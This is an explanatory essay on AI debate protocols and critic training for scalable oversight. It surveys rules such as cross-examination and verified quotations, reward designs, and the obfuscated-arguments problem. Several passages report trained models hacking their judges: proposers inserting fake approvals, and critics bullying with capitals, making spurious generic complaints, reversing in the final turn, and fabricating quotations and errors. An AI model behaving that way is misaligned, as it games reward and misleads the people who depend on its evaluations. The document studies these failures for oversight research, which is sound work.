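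A reader of the writeup questioned whether two copies of a model would each know everything the other knows, since each might concentrate on its own side of the argument. The reply was that the debaters would share internal computations as well as weights, perhaps as two outputs of one model. But this was a rough idea, and it doesn't apply to debates between different models.

Barnes and colleagues suggested putting human debaters in teams of two, but had not tested this. A and B debate while their partners wait outside. If A suspects that B has changed the meaning of a claim, B's partner comes in, reads the debate and B's notes up to that claim, and answers A's question. A's partner then reads the whole debate with both answers and guesses which one came from B's partner. A's team wins if the guess is right.

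A commenter objected that a blind guess is right half the time. A team with a 30% chance of winning the debate would raise its chance to 50% by making a spurious challenge, even if a wrong guess meant losing. The commenter argued that a spurious challenge should almost never succeed.

Another suggestion was to let A ask a yes-or-no question and win if B and B's partner give different answers. This removes the blind guess, but A could ask a question so obscure that two honest people would disagree. In the drug debate, the critic might ask whether a "benefit" includes the relief of patients who would have survived anyway. The proposer and an honest partner could easily answer differently without either having changed the argument. B and B's partner could also agree to answer yes to everything, but A can counter this by phrasing a question so that a yes damages B's case.

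Counting a contradiction only if the judge thinks it affects the answer would prevent some of this abuse. For example, a disagreement about whether 20% is a relative reduction would count, but one about the relief of survivors wouldn't. Debaters would then spend time arguing about relevance, and a weak judge would sometimes get it wrong.

### Quotations the judge can trust

A much cheaper rule is to have a program check every quotation against its source. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes an early test with AI debaters, based on Claude 2, who argued about the answer to a question on a text that the judge couldn't see. The debaters put quotations inside special tags, and a program marked each one as verified or unverified. The judge had instructions to trust only the verified ones. (The human debates that Michael and colleagues ran also used verified quotations.)

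After 50 steps of training for both debaters and judge, the judge was right 77.7% of the time, up from 73.1%. A judge who saw only the question and the two answers was right about 67% of the time. But *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) lists this project among those where training did not significantly raise accuracy. The test also had no version without verified quotations, so it doesn't show how much the rule helped.

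The sample debates show a weakness of the rule. In one, a debater argued that a character called Johnny was amused by a Mrs. Perkins, and quoted the same line about Johnny laughing as evidence for two different incidents. The program verified the line both times because the words are in the story, but it couldn't check what Johnny was laughing at.

In the other, the question is whether a character took a companion to a time machine factory or to a prison. The correct answer is the prison, but the program marked the main quotation for it as unverified, while every quotation for the factory passed. Even a harmless copying error made a quotation fail the check. A judge who followed the instructions closely would have had good reason to pick the wrong answer.

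The program also can't catch a vague dismissal that contains no quotation. Early in the project, debaters learned to introduce wrong answers by saying that the other choice might seem right "at first glance" but that a closer look favored theirs. The researchers report that training the judge alongside the debaters solved this. A rule could also require anyone who alleges a misreading to quote both the claim and the passage it supposedly misreads. The drug critic would then have to quote the death rates, or at least some line from the study.

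Even when every quotation is genuine, the judge still has to decide what the evidence means. *Beyond Risk Cues* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for detecting scam videos in which one model argues that a video is a scam and another argues that it isn't, each with an opening and a rebuttal. A program checks that quotations match the video's title, description or speech, and that any cited frames exist. One video offered viewers a chance to win a $50 Walmart gift card if they liked, subscribed and commented. The prosecution called this a suspicious exchange of actions for a reward, and the defense said it was ordinary promotion that asked for no payment or passwords. All 13 citations passed the check, and the judge correctly sided with the defense.

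Wang and colleagues also wrote misleading arguments from genuine evidence and measured how often these arguments made a judge abandon a correct verdict. They tested each judge both with the misleading opening alone and with openings and rebuttals from both sides.

| Judge | Misled by one side alone | Misled after hearing both sides |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.1V, no training on the task | 57.6% | 10.5% |
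| GLM-4.1V, trained without debates | 12.2% | 2.3% |
| GLM-4.1V, trained on debates | 4.4% | 0.2% |
| GPT-6.1-sol, no training on the task | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, no training on the task | 0.8% | 1.6% |

Verified quotations did little to protect the untrained GLM judge, but a reply from the other side helped a lot. The strongest models were hard to mislead either way. As with the earlier project, Wang and colleagues didn't run the debates without the quotation check.

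In the drug debate, the proposer can quote the 20% reduction word for word and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) raises a general problem for oversight, which is that a debate can establish true statements while one side's framing controls how a person interprets them. Checking quotations can show that a claimed misreading never happened, but if the misreading is real, someone still has to explain it.

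### Restating the other side's view

Another easy-to-apply rule requires debaters to restate an opponent's view before attacking it. The opponent must then accept the restatement or say what is wrong with it. The psychologist Carl Rogers recommended this for heated arguments in 1951, and the game theorist Anatol Rapoport later proposed it for debates. No experiments seem to have tested it in AI debate.

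The drug critic might write, "You call the benefit large because deaths fell by a fifth, no matter how few patients were dying." If the proposer accepts this, the critic can give the death rates and argue that the starting risk matters. If the proposer replies, "No, I assumed that half of the patients were dying," the judge learns of a factual mistake that anyone can check in Table 2. Either reply is more useful to the judge than a vague accusation.

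The rule is especially suited to the defensive claim "you misunderstood me", because the speaker only has to correct a restatement of what they meant. But it needs a limit, because an evasive debater could reject every restatement with "that's not quite it". For example, after two attempts the judge could use the latest restatement unless the speaker has identified a specific way it differs from what they meant.

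Requiring critics to restate the proposer's view does less against a critic who says that the study is more nuanced, because that critic can restate the view perfectly and still not say what is wrong with it. Requiring the proposer to restate the *criticism* could even help a bluffer. If the proposer asks, "Do you mean that 20% is only a relative reduction?", a critic who had no specific objection in mind can just say yes.

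A debater who accepts or rejects a restatement has also seen the debate so far, and can choose whichever meaning is now convenient. Cross-examination avoids this by asking a copy of the debater from earlier in the debate. It would be easy to combine the two rules by having that copy accept or reject the restatement. Barnes and colleagues' other method for human debaters has a similar effect. If an opponent's answer surprises a debater, the opponent commits to that answer and they replay the debate from the point in question. Once they reach the end without another replay, each side has shown that it can predict what the other means. But both have to act in good faith, because a losing debater could keep restarting the debate.

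### Simpler rules in recent protocols

Recent experiments mostly omit cross-examination. In their 2026 study, Carro and colleagues instructed debaters to "stay consistent with your assigned statement," never concede, and counter criticism, but did not require them to answer questions directly. Elasky and colleagues used only speeches from a proposer and a critic in their main debates.

Some protocols let the judge ask questions instead. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) tested letting the judge ask for clarification after each round. This brought no improvement with human judges, so Kenton and colleagues left such questions out of their 2024 experiments. A judge's questions are probably weaker than cross-examination, since a weak judge may not know what to ask and the debater answers with full knowledge of the debate.

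In the protocol by Zhang and colleagues, a person checks one model's claim, which stays fixed throughout, and rejects it if it hasn't passed enough checks when the rounds run out. The model therefore gains nothing by stalling. Similarly, a debate could drop a charge of misunderstanding if the critic hasn't explained it by the last round, without making the critic lose the whole debate.

In May 2026, a former competitive debater argued in the forum post *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* for borrowing rules from American school debates, which include cross-examination after each opening speech and forbid new arguments in the final speeches. A researcher replied that critics should have to raise each objection in their first speech or in direct response to something new. This would stop a critic from hinting at a misunderstanding early and explaining it only when the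 proposer can no longer reply. Other replies warned that human debate formats show more about how debate fails than how to make it work. Debaters in these formats have learned to speak extremely fast and to misuse phrases like "structural reasons" because judges reward these habits.

Sometimes a debater can commit to a number. A forum user called lunatic at large gives the example of testing whether a design is watertight with a computer simulation, which divides space into small cells. One debater promises that every simulation with cells smaller than 1 cm will show the design is watertight, and the other that every simulation with cells smaller than 1 mm will show a leak. The judge runs a simulation with cells smaller than 1 mm, which both promises cover, so at least one debater is shown to be wrong. The judge of the drug debate could similarly ask each side how many lives the drug must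 save per thousand patients for its benefit to be large. If the proposer says five and the critic says fifty, both can accept that the drug saves ten and disagree only about the meaning of "large".

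## What critics learn when they are trained

Debate rules constrain a critic during a debate, but its habits depend on what it was rewarded for in training. If it was rewarded for claims like "this misunderstands the study, which is far more nuanced", it will make them more often. Developers have trained critics to satisfy human raters, to help another model correct its answer and to persuade a judge. An unexplained charge of misunderstanding earns much more reward under some of these goals than under others.

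### Early critics and invented bugs

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to write critiques by imitating ones that people had written, mainly of short summaries. With the models' help, people found about 50% more flaws in the summaries. But imitation rewards a critique for resembling the examples, whether or not it is right, so a critic trained this way will probably be about as specific as the people it copies.

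Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI described CriticGPT in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). Paid programmers inserted bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, then rated critiques of the code. The researchers trained a reward model on these ratings and used it to train CriticGPT. CriticGPT caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also invented problems.

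The researchers could adjust the balance between finding real bugs and avoiding invented ones without retraining CriticGPT. They had it write several critiques of the same code, added a bonus to each critique's reward model score for every passage of code it highlighted, and kept the critique with the highest total. With a larger bonus, the selected critiques reported more real bugs and more invented ones. Highlighting a passage amounts to claiming that there is a problem at a specific place in the code, so this was an early sign that rewarding critics for being specific leads to more false claims as well as more true ones. Programmers working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and invented fewer.

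### Rewarding critiques that lead to a correct answer

A developer can check whether a critique helps instead of asking whether it is good. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, CTRL, that does this for programming problems.

A generator model, which stays fixed while the critic is trained, first writes a program. The critic reads the problem and the program, then writes an analysis, some suggestions and a verdict of correct or incorrect. Its instructions forbid it to supply the solution. The generator revises the program using the critique, and the critic gets a reward of 1 if the revision passes every test in a set and 0 otherwise.

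The method samples eight critiques of the same program and scores each one by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. If two of the eight lead to a program that passes, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so those two score about 1.7 and the other six about −0.6. Training then makes the successful critiques more likely and the others less likely. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every score is zero and the critic learns nothing from that program.

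Before this stage, Xie and colleagues trained the critic on example critiques that a model had written with access to the test results. The table shows the results of one round of critique and revision on CodeContests, a set of hard competition problems. The generator was always Qwen2.5-Coder, and the critic was trained from the same model.

| Critic | Programs that pass after revision | Failing programs fixed | Passing programs broken |
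|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.88% | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, untrained as a critic | 8.36% | 2.30% | 1.82% |
| The same model after the warm-up | 8.36% | 3.52% | 3.03% |
| GPT-4o | 10.67% | 4.85% | 2.06% |
| The same model after full training | 11.76% | 4.73% | 0.85% |

The last two columns are shares of all programs. The trained critic fixed about as many incorrect programs as GPT-4o did but broke fewer than half as many correct ones, which is why it did better. Five rounds of critique raised the pass rate to 16.24%. The trained critic also helped when GPT-4o wrote the programs, raising the pass rate from 20.61% to 23.03% in one round. The gains were smaller on two easier sets of problems.

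An unexplained claim of misunderstanding should score poorly under this reward. In one example from Xie and colleagues, the task is to check whether every odd position in a list holds an odd number. The critic points out that the program also requires even numbers in the even positions, which the generator can fix directly. If the critic had written only that the program misunderstands the task, the generator would have had to find a mistake it had already failed to avoid. Among eight critiques of this program, the unexplained claim would usually score below average, so training would make such claims rarer without the developer needing a rule against vagueness or a judge who can recognize it.

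However, the reward doesn't require the explanation to be true. Another example program counts the stretches of a string of 0s and 1s that contain at most *k* zeros or at most *k* ones. It adds the two counts, so it double-counts stretches that meet both conditions. The critic mentions this overlap but also wrongly claims that the program considers only unbroken runs of the same digit. It then recommends checking every stretch one by one. A generator that followed this advice would produce a correct program, so the critique would earn full reward despite the false claim. The false claim does no harm if the critique only has to help with a repair, but it would mislead a judge about the program.

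### When "you are wrong" is enough

Correction-based rewards can encourage unexplained criticism, because the generator gets a second attempt and may succeed when told only that its first attempt failed. Suppose it fixes a faulty program 40% of the time after an explained critique, 15% of the time after "this is wrong", and never after a critique that wrongly approves the program. A critic then gets the most reward by explaining the fault if it can, and otherwise by saying only "this is wrong".

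CTRL's warm-up even encourages something similar. When a program failed every test, the model writing the example critiques received a hint to give concise feedback asking for a fresh start.

Xie and colleagues didn't test a critic that only calls the program wrong, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the second attempt itself. Most of it probably didn't, since the untrained critic also gave the generator a second attempt and raised the pass rate by only half a percentage point. But that critic may have approved many of the faulty programs, which would have done little to prompt the generator to start again.

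It may be reasonable for a true but unexplained warning to earn some reward here, because a generator can use it by trying again, whereas a debate judge first has to decide whether to believe it. A developer who wants to reward only the explanation could measure how often the generator succeeds after a plain "this is wrong" and credit a critique only for success above that rate. The explained critique would then earn 0.25 on average and the unexplained warning nothing. Wrongly approving the program should also earn nothing, not a negative amount. Otherwise the change would have no effect in CTRL, which compares critiques of the same program only with each other, so subtracting 0.15 from all of them would leave their relative scores unchanged.

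Unexplained claims of misunderstanding can also lead a model to abandon a correct answer, as the "Are you sure?" experiments showed. Whether a correction-based reward discourages such claims depends on how it scores a correct answer that stays correct.

### Critics that object too little or too much

Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, tried three such rewards on school mathematics problems, using a small model with 3 billion parameters:

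| Original answer | Revised answer | Reward for a right final answer | Reward for improvement | Reward for correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right | Right | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The rewards for a right final answer and for improvement made critics too conservative. They learned to leave right answers alone but didn't get much better at fixing wrong ones. The reward for correction made them too aggressive, so they fixed more wrong answers but kept making right ones wrong.

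For example, suppose 30% of answers are wrong and a critic can't tell which. When it challenges answers without explanation, the generator fixes 15% of the wrong ones and makes 30% of the right ones wrong. A critic that approves everything leaves 70% of the answers right and earns an average correction reward of 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. A critic that challenges everything leaves only 53.5% right but earns 0.143, because the reward for a repaired answer is five times the reward for a right answer that stays right. Under either of the other two rewards, the same critic should approve everything.

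In all three cases, the critics got better at judging one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worse at judging the other. Xi and colleagues therefore split the training into two stages. In the first, the critic earns 1 if its verdict on the original answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, so a critic that wrote only "this is wrong" could earn full reward when the answer was wrong. The second stage adds the reward for a right final answer, so explanations start to matter. It also keeps rewarding correct verdicts so that the critic doesn't forget how to reach them. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the researchers report gains of 9.02% on the kinds of tasks used in training and 5.70% on others.

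*RefCritic* (2025) also combines a reward for correct verdicts with one for useful feedback. Its critic learned to identify the faulty step in a solution even though the training data didn't label individual steps. This suggests that critics can learn to locate errors accurately without a separate reward for naming the right step.

### Debate training at Google DeepMind

All of these methods need tests or an answer key to check the revised answer. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) relies instead on preferences between revised answers, but those preferences may be mistaken. In debate training, the reward comes from a judge the critic is trying to persuade, and that judge may also be mistaken.

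In their August 2026 study at Google DeepMind, Kenton and colleagues tested how well this works. A model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash played both proposer and critic, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was the judge. The problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. The judge could solve about 67% of them by itself. The proposer started slightly below that and soon overtook it. The proposer chose its own answer, whereas *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* had assigned debaters the wrong answer about half the time.

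The proposer and critic divided the reward according to the judge's eight votes. For comparison, the researchers trained one proposer with the same judge but no critic, and another with the true answers. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with the true answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the other two methods.

The gain of two percentage points is modest, and the researchers consider what happened after accuracy peaked more important. Without a critic, the proposer's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. The proposer had learned to write passages in which the judge or an imaginary critic approved of its work. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such passages, and by 60% nearly all did. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, accuracy levelled off near its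 peak. This stability matters in practice because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

The comparison is based on four debate runs, three runs without a critic, and only one run with the true answers. The researchers calculate a 99.87% probability that debate reaches a higher peak than training without a critic, but acknowledge that this estimate is overconfident because they treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

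The critic learned to point out steps that the proposer had skipped or failed to justify, which often convinced the judge. It also learned not to concede that a solution was correct, which it did often early in training but rarely by the end. One version of its instructions called it an "Honest Broker" and told it to confirm correct solutions, while another told it to find the strongest evidence against the proposer. Both led to the same behavior because conceding loses votes. An instruction to explain every charge of misunderstanding would probably lose its effect in the same way if unexplained charges still won votes.

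### A proof rule for the proposer only

The judge's instructions did include one strict rule against unsupported claims. If the proposer relied on an advanced result, such as a theorem from a research paper, without fully proving it, the judge had to mark the solution incorrect. Standard facts from an undergraduate mathematics degree needed no proof, and the judge decided which results were standard. The instructions warned that the proposer might cite results that don't exist.

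This is the harshest kind of penalty, since one unsupported step loses the whole debate. It seems reasonable in this setting, because the proposer had no word limit on its solution and could have included the proof. But the rule applied only to the proposer. The judge was told to ignore persuasive language and assess the critique critically, but not what support the critic had to provide.

A matching rule might give no credit for a claim of misreading unless the critic quotes the passage and says how the proposer misread it. Kenton and colleagues didn't test such a rule, but their post about the study suggests that rules in the judge's prompt might help stop critics from hacking the judge.

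### Why the critic needed a word limit

In preliminary experiments without a word limit, the critic eventually won almost every debate just by writing more, and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. Accuracy probably fell because a proposer that loses almost every debate gets about the same reward for right answers as for wrong ones, so it has little to learn from.

The researchers solved this by limiting the critic to 50, 100 or 150 words. They stated the limit in the critic's instructions and deducted points in proportion to any excess. The critic could still reason privately at any length. Training went similarly under all three limits, though with 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the debate.

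Even with the limits, the critic tried to bully the judge. According to the researchers' post, it wrote in bold and capitals and demanded that the judge reject the solution, claiming a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw. Such a claim fits easily into 50 words and can be made about any solution.

The substantiated charge about the drug study also fits, since it has only 20 words. In a harder case, the proposer in a debate had to find the smallest possible value of an expression. It worked out a lower bound for one quantity and assumed that the quantity could reach it. The critic, limited to 100 words, replied that at that bound, an equation that needed three positive solutions has only one real solution. This was correct, but the critic did not show why, so the judge had to work it out at length before ruling against the proposer.

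A word limit can force an honest critic to leave out steps of its argument, and a judge that can't fill them in might reject a correct critique as a bluff. The limit doesn't affect unexplained charges, which are already short. One possible compromise is to exempt quotations that a program has verified, or to allow extra words for a calculation. The critic would have to use the extra space for material the judge can check, although a long false calculation could still wear down a weak judge.

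### Critics that won with generic complaints

In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) found that the critic came to dominate more openly. They also trained one model to propose and criticize solutions to competition mathematics problems. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the judge was a weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B. In the longer version of the debate, the proposer answered the critique and the critic spoke last.

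The critic learned to condemn every solution harshly, which the researchers call a spurious-critique strategy. In one critique, it called the proposal incomplete and wrote that "it fails to meet the standard of a complete proof" and was "not sufficient as a proof". The quoted words include no specific step or error, so the charge is as unexplained as the drug critic's, though more forceful. Like Healy's complaint about nuance, the charge of incompleteness can be made against almost any solution, since no solution proves everything.

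In the longer debates, the critic also learned to agree that "the proposal appears correct" and then declare it "INCORRECT" in its final turn, which the researchers call back-stabbing. The proposer had no objection to answer in its rebuttal and no turn left to respond to the reversal. Banning new objections in the final speech would stop this, though the critic could still make a generic objection in its first turn.

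After about 50 training steps, the Llama judge's verdicts became much less accurate, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The same happened with a stronger judge, a copy of the debaters' own model, but more slowly and less severely.

Surprisingly, the proposer kept getting better. With the weaker judge, its accuracy ended up between that of a proposer trained without a critic and that of one trained on the true answers. An invented example shows how this is possible. If the judge accepts 20% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, it rejects most right answers, but a right answer still earns four times as much as a wrong one. The proposer stops learning only when the critic wins so often that this difference disappears. (The published curves come from one training run per setting, and the researchers had put more work into the debate prompts than into the prompts for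 the version without a critic.)

They attribute the spurious critiques to the critic speaking last and always gaining when the judge rejects a solution. Both conditions also applied in the main DeepMind experiments, where the critic did learn to find real gaps. Kenton and colleagues note that the model Wells and colleagues trained could already solve most of its problems and found judging easy, whereas the DeepMind model still had much to learn in both roles. This might help explain the generic complaints, because a critic has few real errors to find if most solutions are correct. But the two studies also used different models, judges and instructions, so it is hard to be sure.

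Some researchers don't mind if the critic lies. Kenton and colleagues plan to keep only the proposer's first answer once training is over, and they compare the critic to a lawyer who argues a case whether or not the client is guilty. On this view, bluffs matter only if they make the proposer worse. That is fair when the developer discards the critic, but a critic trained to bluff would be a poor assistant for people reviewing AI work, which is what CriticGPT was for. The DeepMind critic and proposer are also the same model, and nobody has measured whether learning to bluff as the critic makes it bluff as the proposer.

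### From vague charges to invented ones

Penalizing vagueness could lead critics to invent specifics. Neither study tests this directly, because neither penalized vague critiques, but both show when critics invent things without such a penalty.

The clearest case comes from the DeepMind study, in which the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. The critic came to rely on the fabricated quotations and false charges of misreading described earlier. This happened without a rule against vagueness, since inventions were enough to win votes. In one variant, the researchers told the critic to mislead this judge. Early in training, the critic was vague and pedantic about the wording of problems, but later it fabricated arithmetic errors and other flaws, presumably because specific lies persuaded the judge more often.

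The standard judge was harder to fool. In one debate, the proposer had to find every *x* for which three logarithms form a geometric sequence, where each term is the previous one times a fixed number, and correctly answered 64 and 1/4. The critic objected that the proposer had contradicted itself in the case where the first term is zero. That case gives the sequence 0, 1, 2/3, which can't be geometric because no multiple of 0 is 1. The judge worked this out, called part of the critique a misunderstanding and ruled for the proposer. Kenton and colleagues chose this debate as an example of a failed bluff, so it doesn't show how often such bluffs fail.

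A rule against vagueness can change how a critic bluffs without making its bluffs more successful. Suppose a judge accepts 20% of unexplained claims of misunderstanding but only 10% of invented errors, because it checks details. A bluffing critic will make unexplained claims. If a new rule makes those worthless, the critic will switch to inventing errors and succeed half as often. If the judge instead accepts 40% of invented errors, the critic will already be inventing them before the rule is introduced, so the rule will change nothing.

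This argument assumes that the judge's behavior and the critic's skill stay the same, but both could change. A judge who knows that vague charges earn no reward may come to trust anything that cites a table number. A critic that has to invent errors will also get more practice at it, and its success rate might rise from 10% to well above the 20% that bare charges used to achieve. The worry is therefore justified for judges that can't check what they read. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, debate helped only the judges that kept checking answers for themselves.

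### What the judge has to check

An automatic quotation check would have exposed the fabricated quotations in the DeepMind debates, but to catch an invented arithmetic error, the judge has to redo the named step. The difference between the standard and weakened judges suggests that a judge needs room to reason to do this reliably. Limiting the judge's reasoning to save money could therefore undo the benefit of requiring specifics.

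Proposers can help the judge check a critique by responding to it. Kenton and colleagues found that the weakened judge's verdicts stayed accurate longest when the proposer could answer the critique. Accuracy on the problems then nearly matched that of debates with the standard judge and no rebuttal. In one of these debates, the critic told the judge to examine the proposer's correct calculation of a derivative but, as with "this misreads Table 2", didn't say what was supposedly wrong. The proposer replied that the critic had misrepresented its argument and explained the relevant steps, and the judge ruled in the proposer's favor. However, proposers learned to use capital letters and accusations in their rebuttals. An early test with the standard judge found no benefit from adding a rebuttal.

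The results of checking must also affect the reward. In the DeepMind study, a critic could expect few votes whether it conceded or invented a critique that failed, so it lost almost nothing by inventing one. A large enough penalty for failed inventions, calculated in the same way as the earlier penalty for bluffs, would make conceding the better choice. Wells and colleagues suggest penalizing the critic heavily whenever the proposer can show that a critique is spurious. The proposer would then have a reason to call every critique spurious, so it should have to say which claim is false and why.

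Another option is to reward the critic for leading the judge to the truth instead of for winning. Kenton and colleagues tried this with problems whose answers they knew. The critic improved only slowly, even though it could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones when rewarded directly for doing so. They suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent to learn from, or too hard to change. The method needs known answers, so a developer could use it on only some of the training problems and would have to hope that the critic stays honest on the rest.

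Developers might also leave the critic untrained. *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026) imitated training by generating up to 20 answers to each of ten programming questions and picking the one that did best with the judge. Without a critic, the chosen answers won more often but were less accurate. Adding a critic removed the problem, and also selecting the most successful critiques brought only small gains that could be due to chance. In the DeepMind study, however, early experiments with untrained critics went no better than those with no critic. The results may differ because picking the best of 20 answers puts much less pressure on a critic than thousands of rounds of training, during which a proposer can learn which errors a fixed critic misses.

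## Honest critics who cannot explain the flaw they see

The most serious objection to penalizing unexplained claims of misunderstanding is that an honest critic may have excellent reasons to believe an argument fails without knowing which step is wrong. In the drug debate this would be a temporary problem, because the argument rests on a few figures and the judge could check them all. Checking every step of a 1,000-step argument may be impossible, and a dishonest debater can build such an argument on purpose.

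### One wrong step in 1,000

The OpenAI researchers ran into this after finding ways to deal with evasion and shifting meanings in their physics debates. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that a dishonest debater can often construct a long argument with a fatal error that neither side can find. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Cross-examination doesn't solve it, because a copy of the dishonest debater doesn't know where the error is either.

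Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. The debaters argue over whether it has any prime factors besides itself. The honest debater runs a primality test, which can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors, and gives a short proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks a number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X, so it has none at all.

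At least one of these two claims is false, but the honest debater can't say which. Anyone who could always tell would be able to find a factor by binary search over X. The dishonest debater can falsely make the same complaint about the honest proof, saying that one of its steps must be wrong but it is hard to say which, so the judge hears the same complaint from both sides.

Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would defeat debate. The honest debater could explain that checking a short proof is much easier than factoring a huge number, so failing to find a mistake in the proof is good evidence that it has none. They were more worried about ordinary subjects, where the two arguments look alike. They believed they could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had been studying.

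A debater who wants to defend a false claim F can pick a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, then claim both "A" and "if A, then F". If A is true, the second claim is false, and if A is false, the first one is. The debater can then split each claim again so that a true claim produces two true ones and a false claim produces one true and one false. Ten rounds of splitting give 1,024 claims, of which exactly one is false, and nobody knows which.

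Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and only one is flawed. A critic who can tell that the argument fails, but not where, has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the flaw by challenging a random step. Otherwise, the judge sees a correct step and the critic seems to be bluffing, even though the critic was right that the argument fails.

Checking randomly chosen steps rules out a flaw only slowly. Suppose the judge thinks a 1,000-step argument is equally likely to be sound or to have one wrong step. After 100 steps prove correct, the chance of a flaw is still 47%. After 500, it is 33%.

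### Why neither simple rule works

If the judge credits only critics who locate the flaw, the dishonest proposer wins 999 of these 1,000 debates. Training would then reward proposers for making arguments long and hard to search. A penalty for failed challenges makes this worse, because by the earlier formula, any deduction above about 0.001 points would deter an honest critic from challenging if only one in 1,000 challenges succeeds.

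If the judge instead credits critics who say "there is a mistake somewhere in this", anyone can defeat a sound 1,000-step argument by saying it. The proposer can defend any step the judge examines, but a proposer with an obfuscated argument could nearly always do the same.

Asking the critic for a probability doesn't by itself distinguish the flawed argument from the sound one. An honest critic of the flawed argument says each step has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, and a dishonest critic of the sound one can say the same. Barnes and Christiano encountered a version of this problem in their honest physics arguments. One argument already had around 30 claims when they had expanded less than half of it, and the two sides' biggest disagreement about any final claim was between roughly 100% and 96% confidence. Judges often needed to be at least 99% confident in a claim to side with the honest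 debater, which is probably too much to ask of them.

They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if random checks would expose it when it is wrong. Such checks work for short arguments and for robust ones, which fail only if they contain many mistakes.

It is uncertain how often obfuscated arguments would arise in practice. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Barnes said that her team had not robustly shown by experiment that debaters can produce them. The researchers had written some, looked them over and judged that someone could get good at writing them with practice, but they hadn't systematically asked other experts to find the flaws.

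### Answering with probabilities

The main technical reply lets an honest critic win without naming the flaw. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, replace the critic with an estimator, who only has to say how likely each part of the argument is to be true. The debate goes as follows:

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability for the answer.
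2. The prover breaks the claim into a few smaller claims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the smaller claims, including how they depend on one another.
4. The prover picks one of them and says whether the estimate for it is too low, too high or about right.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 with the chosen claim until it is small enough for a person to judge directly.

After each split, the prover's score changes by the difference between the estimator's earlier probability for a claim and the probability that the new estimates imply. The prover gains this amount if they predicted the direction of the difference and loses it if they predicted the opposite. In the last round, the person's verdict replaces the new estimates. Later rounds count for more, and the estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

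Suppose the prover uses the argument with one wrong step in 1,000. The estimator is sure that it contains a mistake but doesn't know where, so they give each half a 50% chance of containing it, each quarter 25%, and so on. When the prover reaches a single step, the estimator gives it a 99.9% chance of being correct. If the prover says this is too low, the prover gains 1 − 0.999 = 0.001 points in the 999 cases out of 1,000 where the step is correct and loses 0.999 points in the one case where it is wrong, so the average gain is zero. The prover could gain on average only by knowing more than the estimator about where the mistake is.

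The estimator also has to say how the steps depend on one another. If they treated the steps as independent, each with a 99.9% chance of being correct, the whole argument would have a 37% chance of being sound. That contradicts the estimator's view that the argument certainly fails, and the prover could collect points for the inconsistency.

The protocol guarantees that an honest prover who can answer every smaller question, and whose argument isn't too fragile, earns at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) points on average, whatever the estimator does. Here *d* is the number of times the prover splits a claim, and ρ limits how fragile the argument may be. If ρ is 4 and the prover splits twice, the minimum is 1/64 of a point. The protocol also guarantees that some estimator with roughly comparable computing power can keep a dishonest prover's reward close to zero. The prover therefore does best, averaged over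 many questions, by giving the right answer, though the judge could still be misled on a particular question.

The second guarantee has some important limits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a suitable estimator exists by describing a procedure for constructing it, but the procedure needs the true answers, so nobody can run it. Training would have to find such an estimator some other way. The estimator's work also grows extremely fast with the number of parts in each split. One factor in the bound is 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten. (An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, which three researchers found, fixed and joined the paper as authors.)

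The estimator must also know roughly what the prover knows. In a discussion of the protocol, Irving wrote that a much stronger prover could make arguments an estimator couldn't defend against. This is a limitation for a weak critic facing a more capable system, but it matters less when the same model plays both roles.

### What happens to sound but fragile arguments

The protocol protects honest critics by making things harder for some honest provers. An argument is ρ-stable if, when each part has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong.

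Suppose an argument claims that most studies of a drug found it effective, and two thirds of them did. At least a quarter of the favorable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. Now suppose an argument has 1,000 steps that must all hold. If exactly one step always fails, the conclusion is certainly wrong even when each step has only a 0.1% chance of error, so ρ is 1,000.

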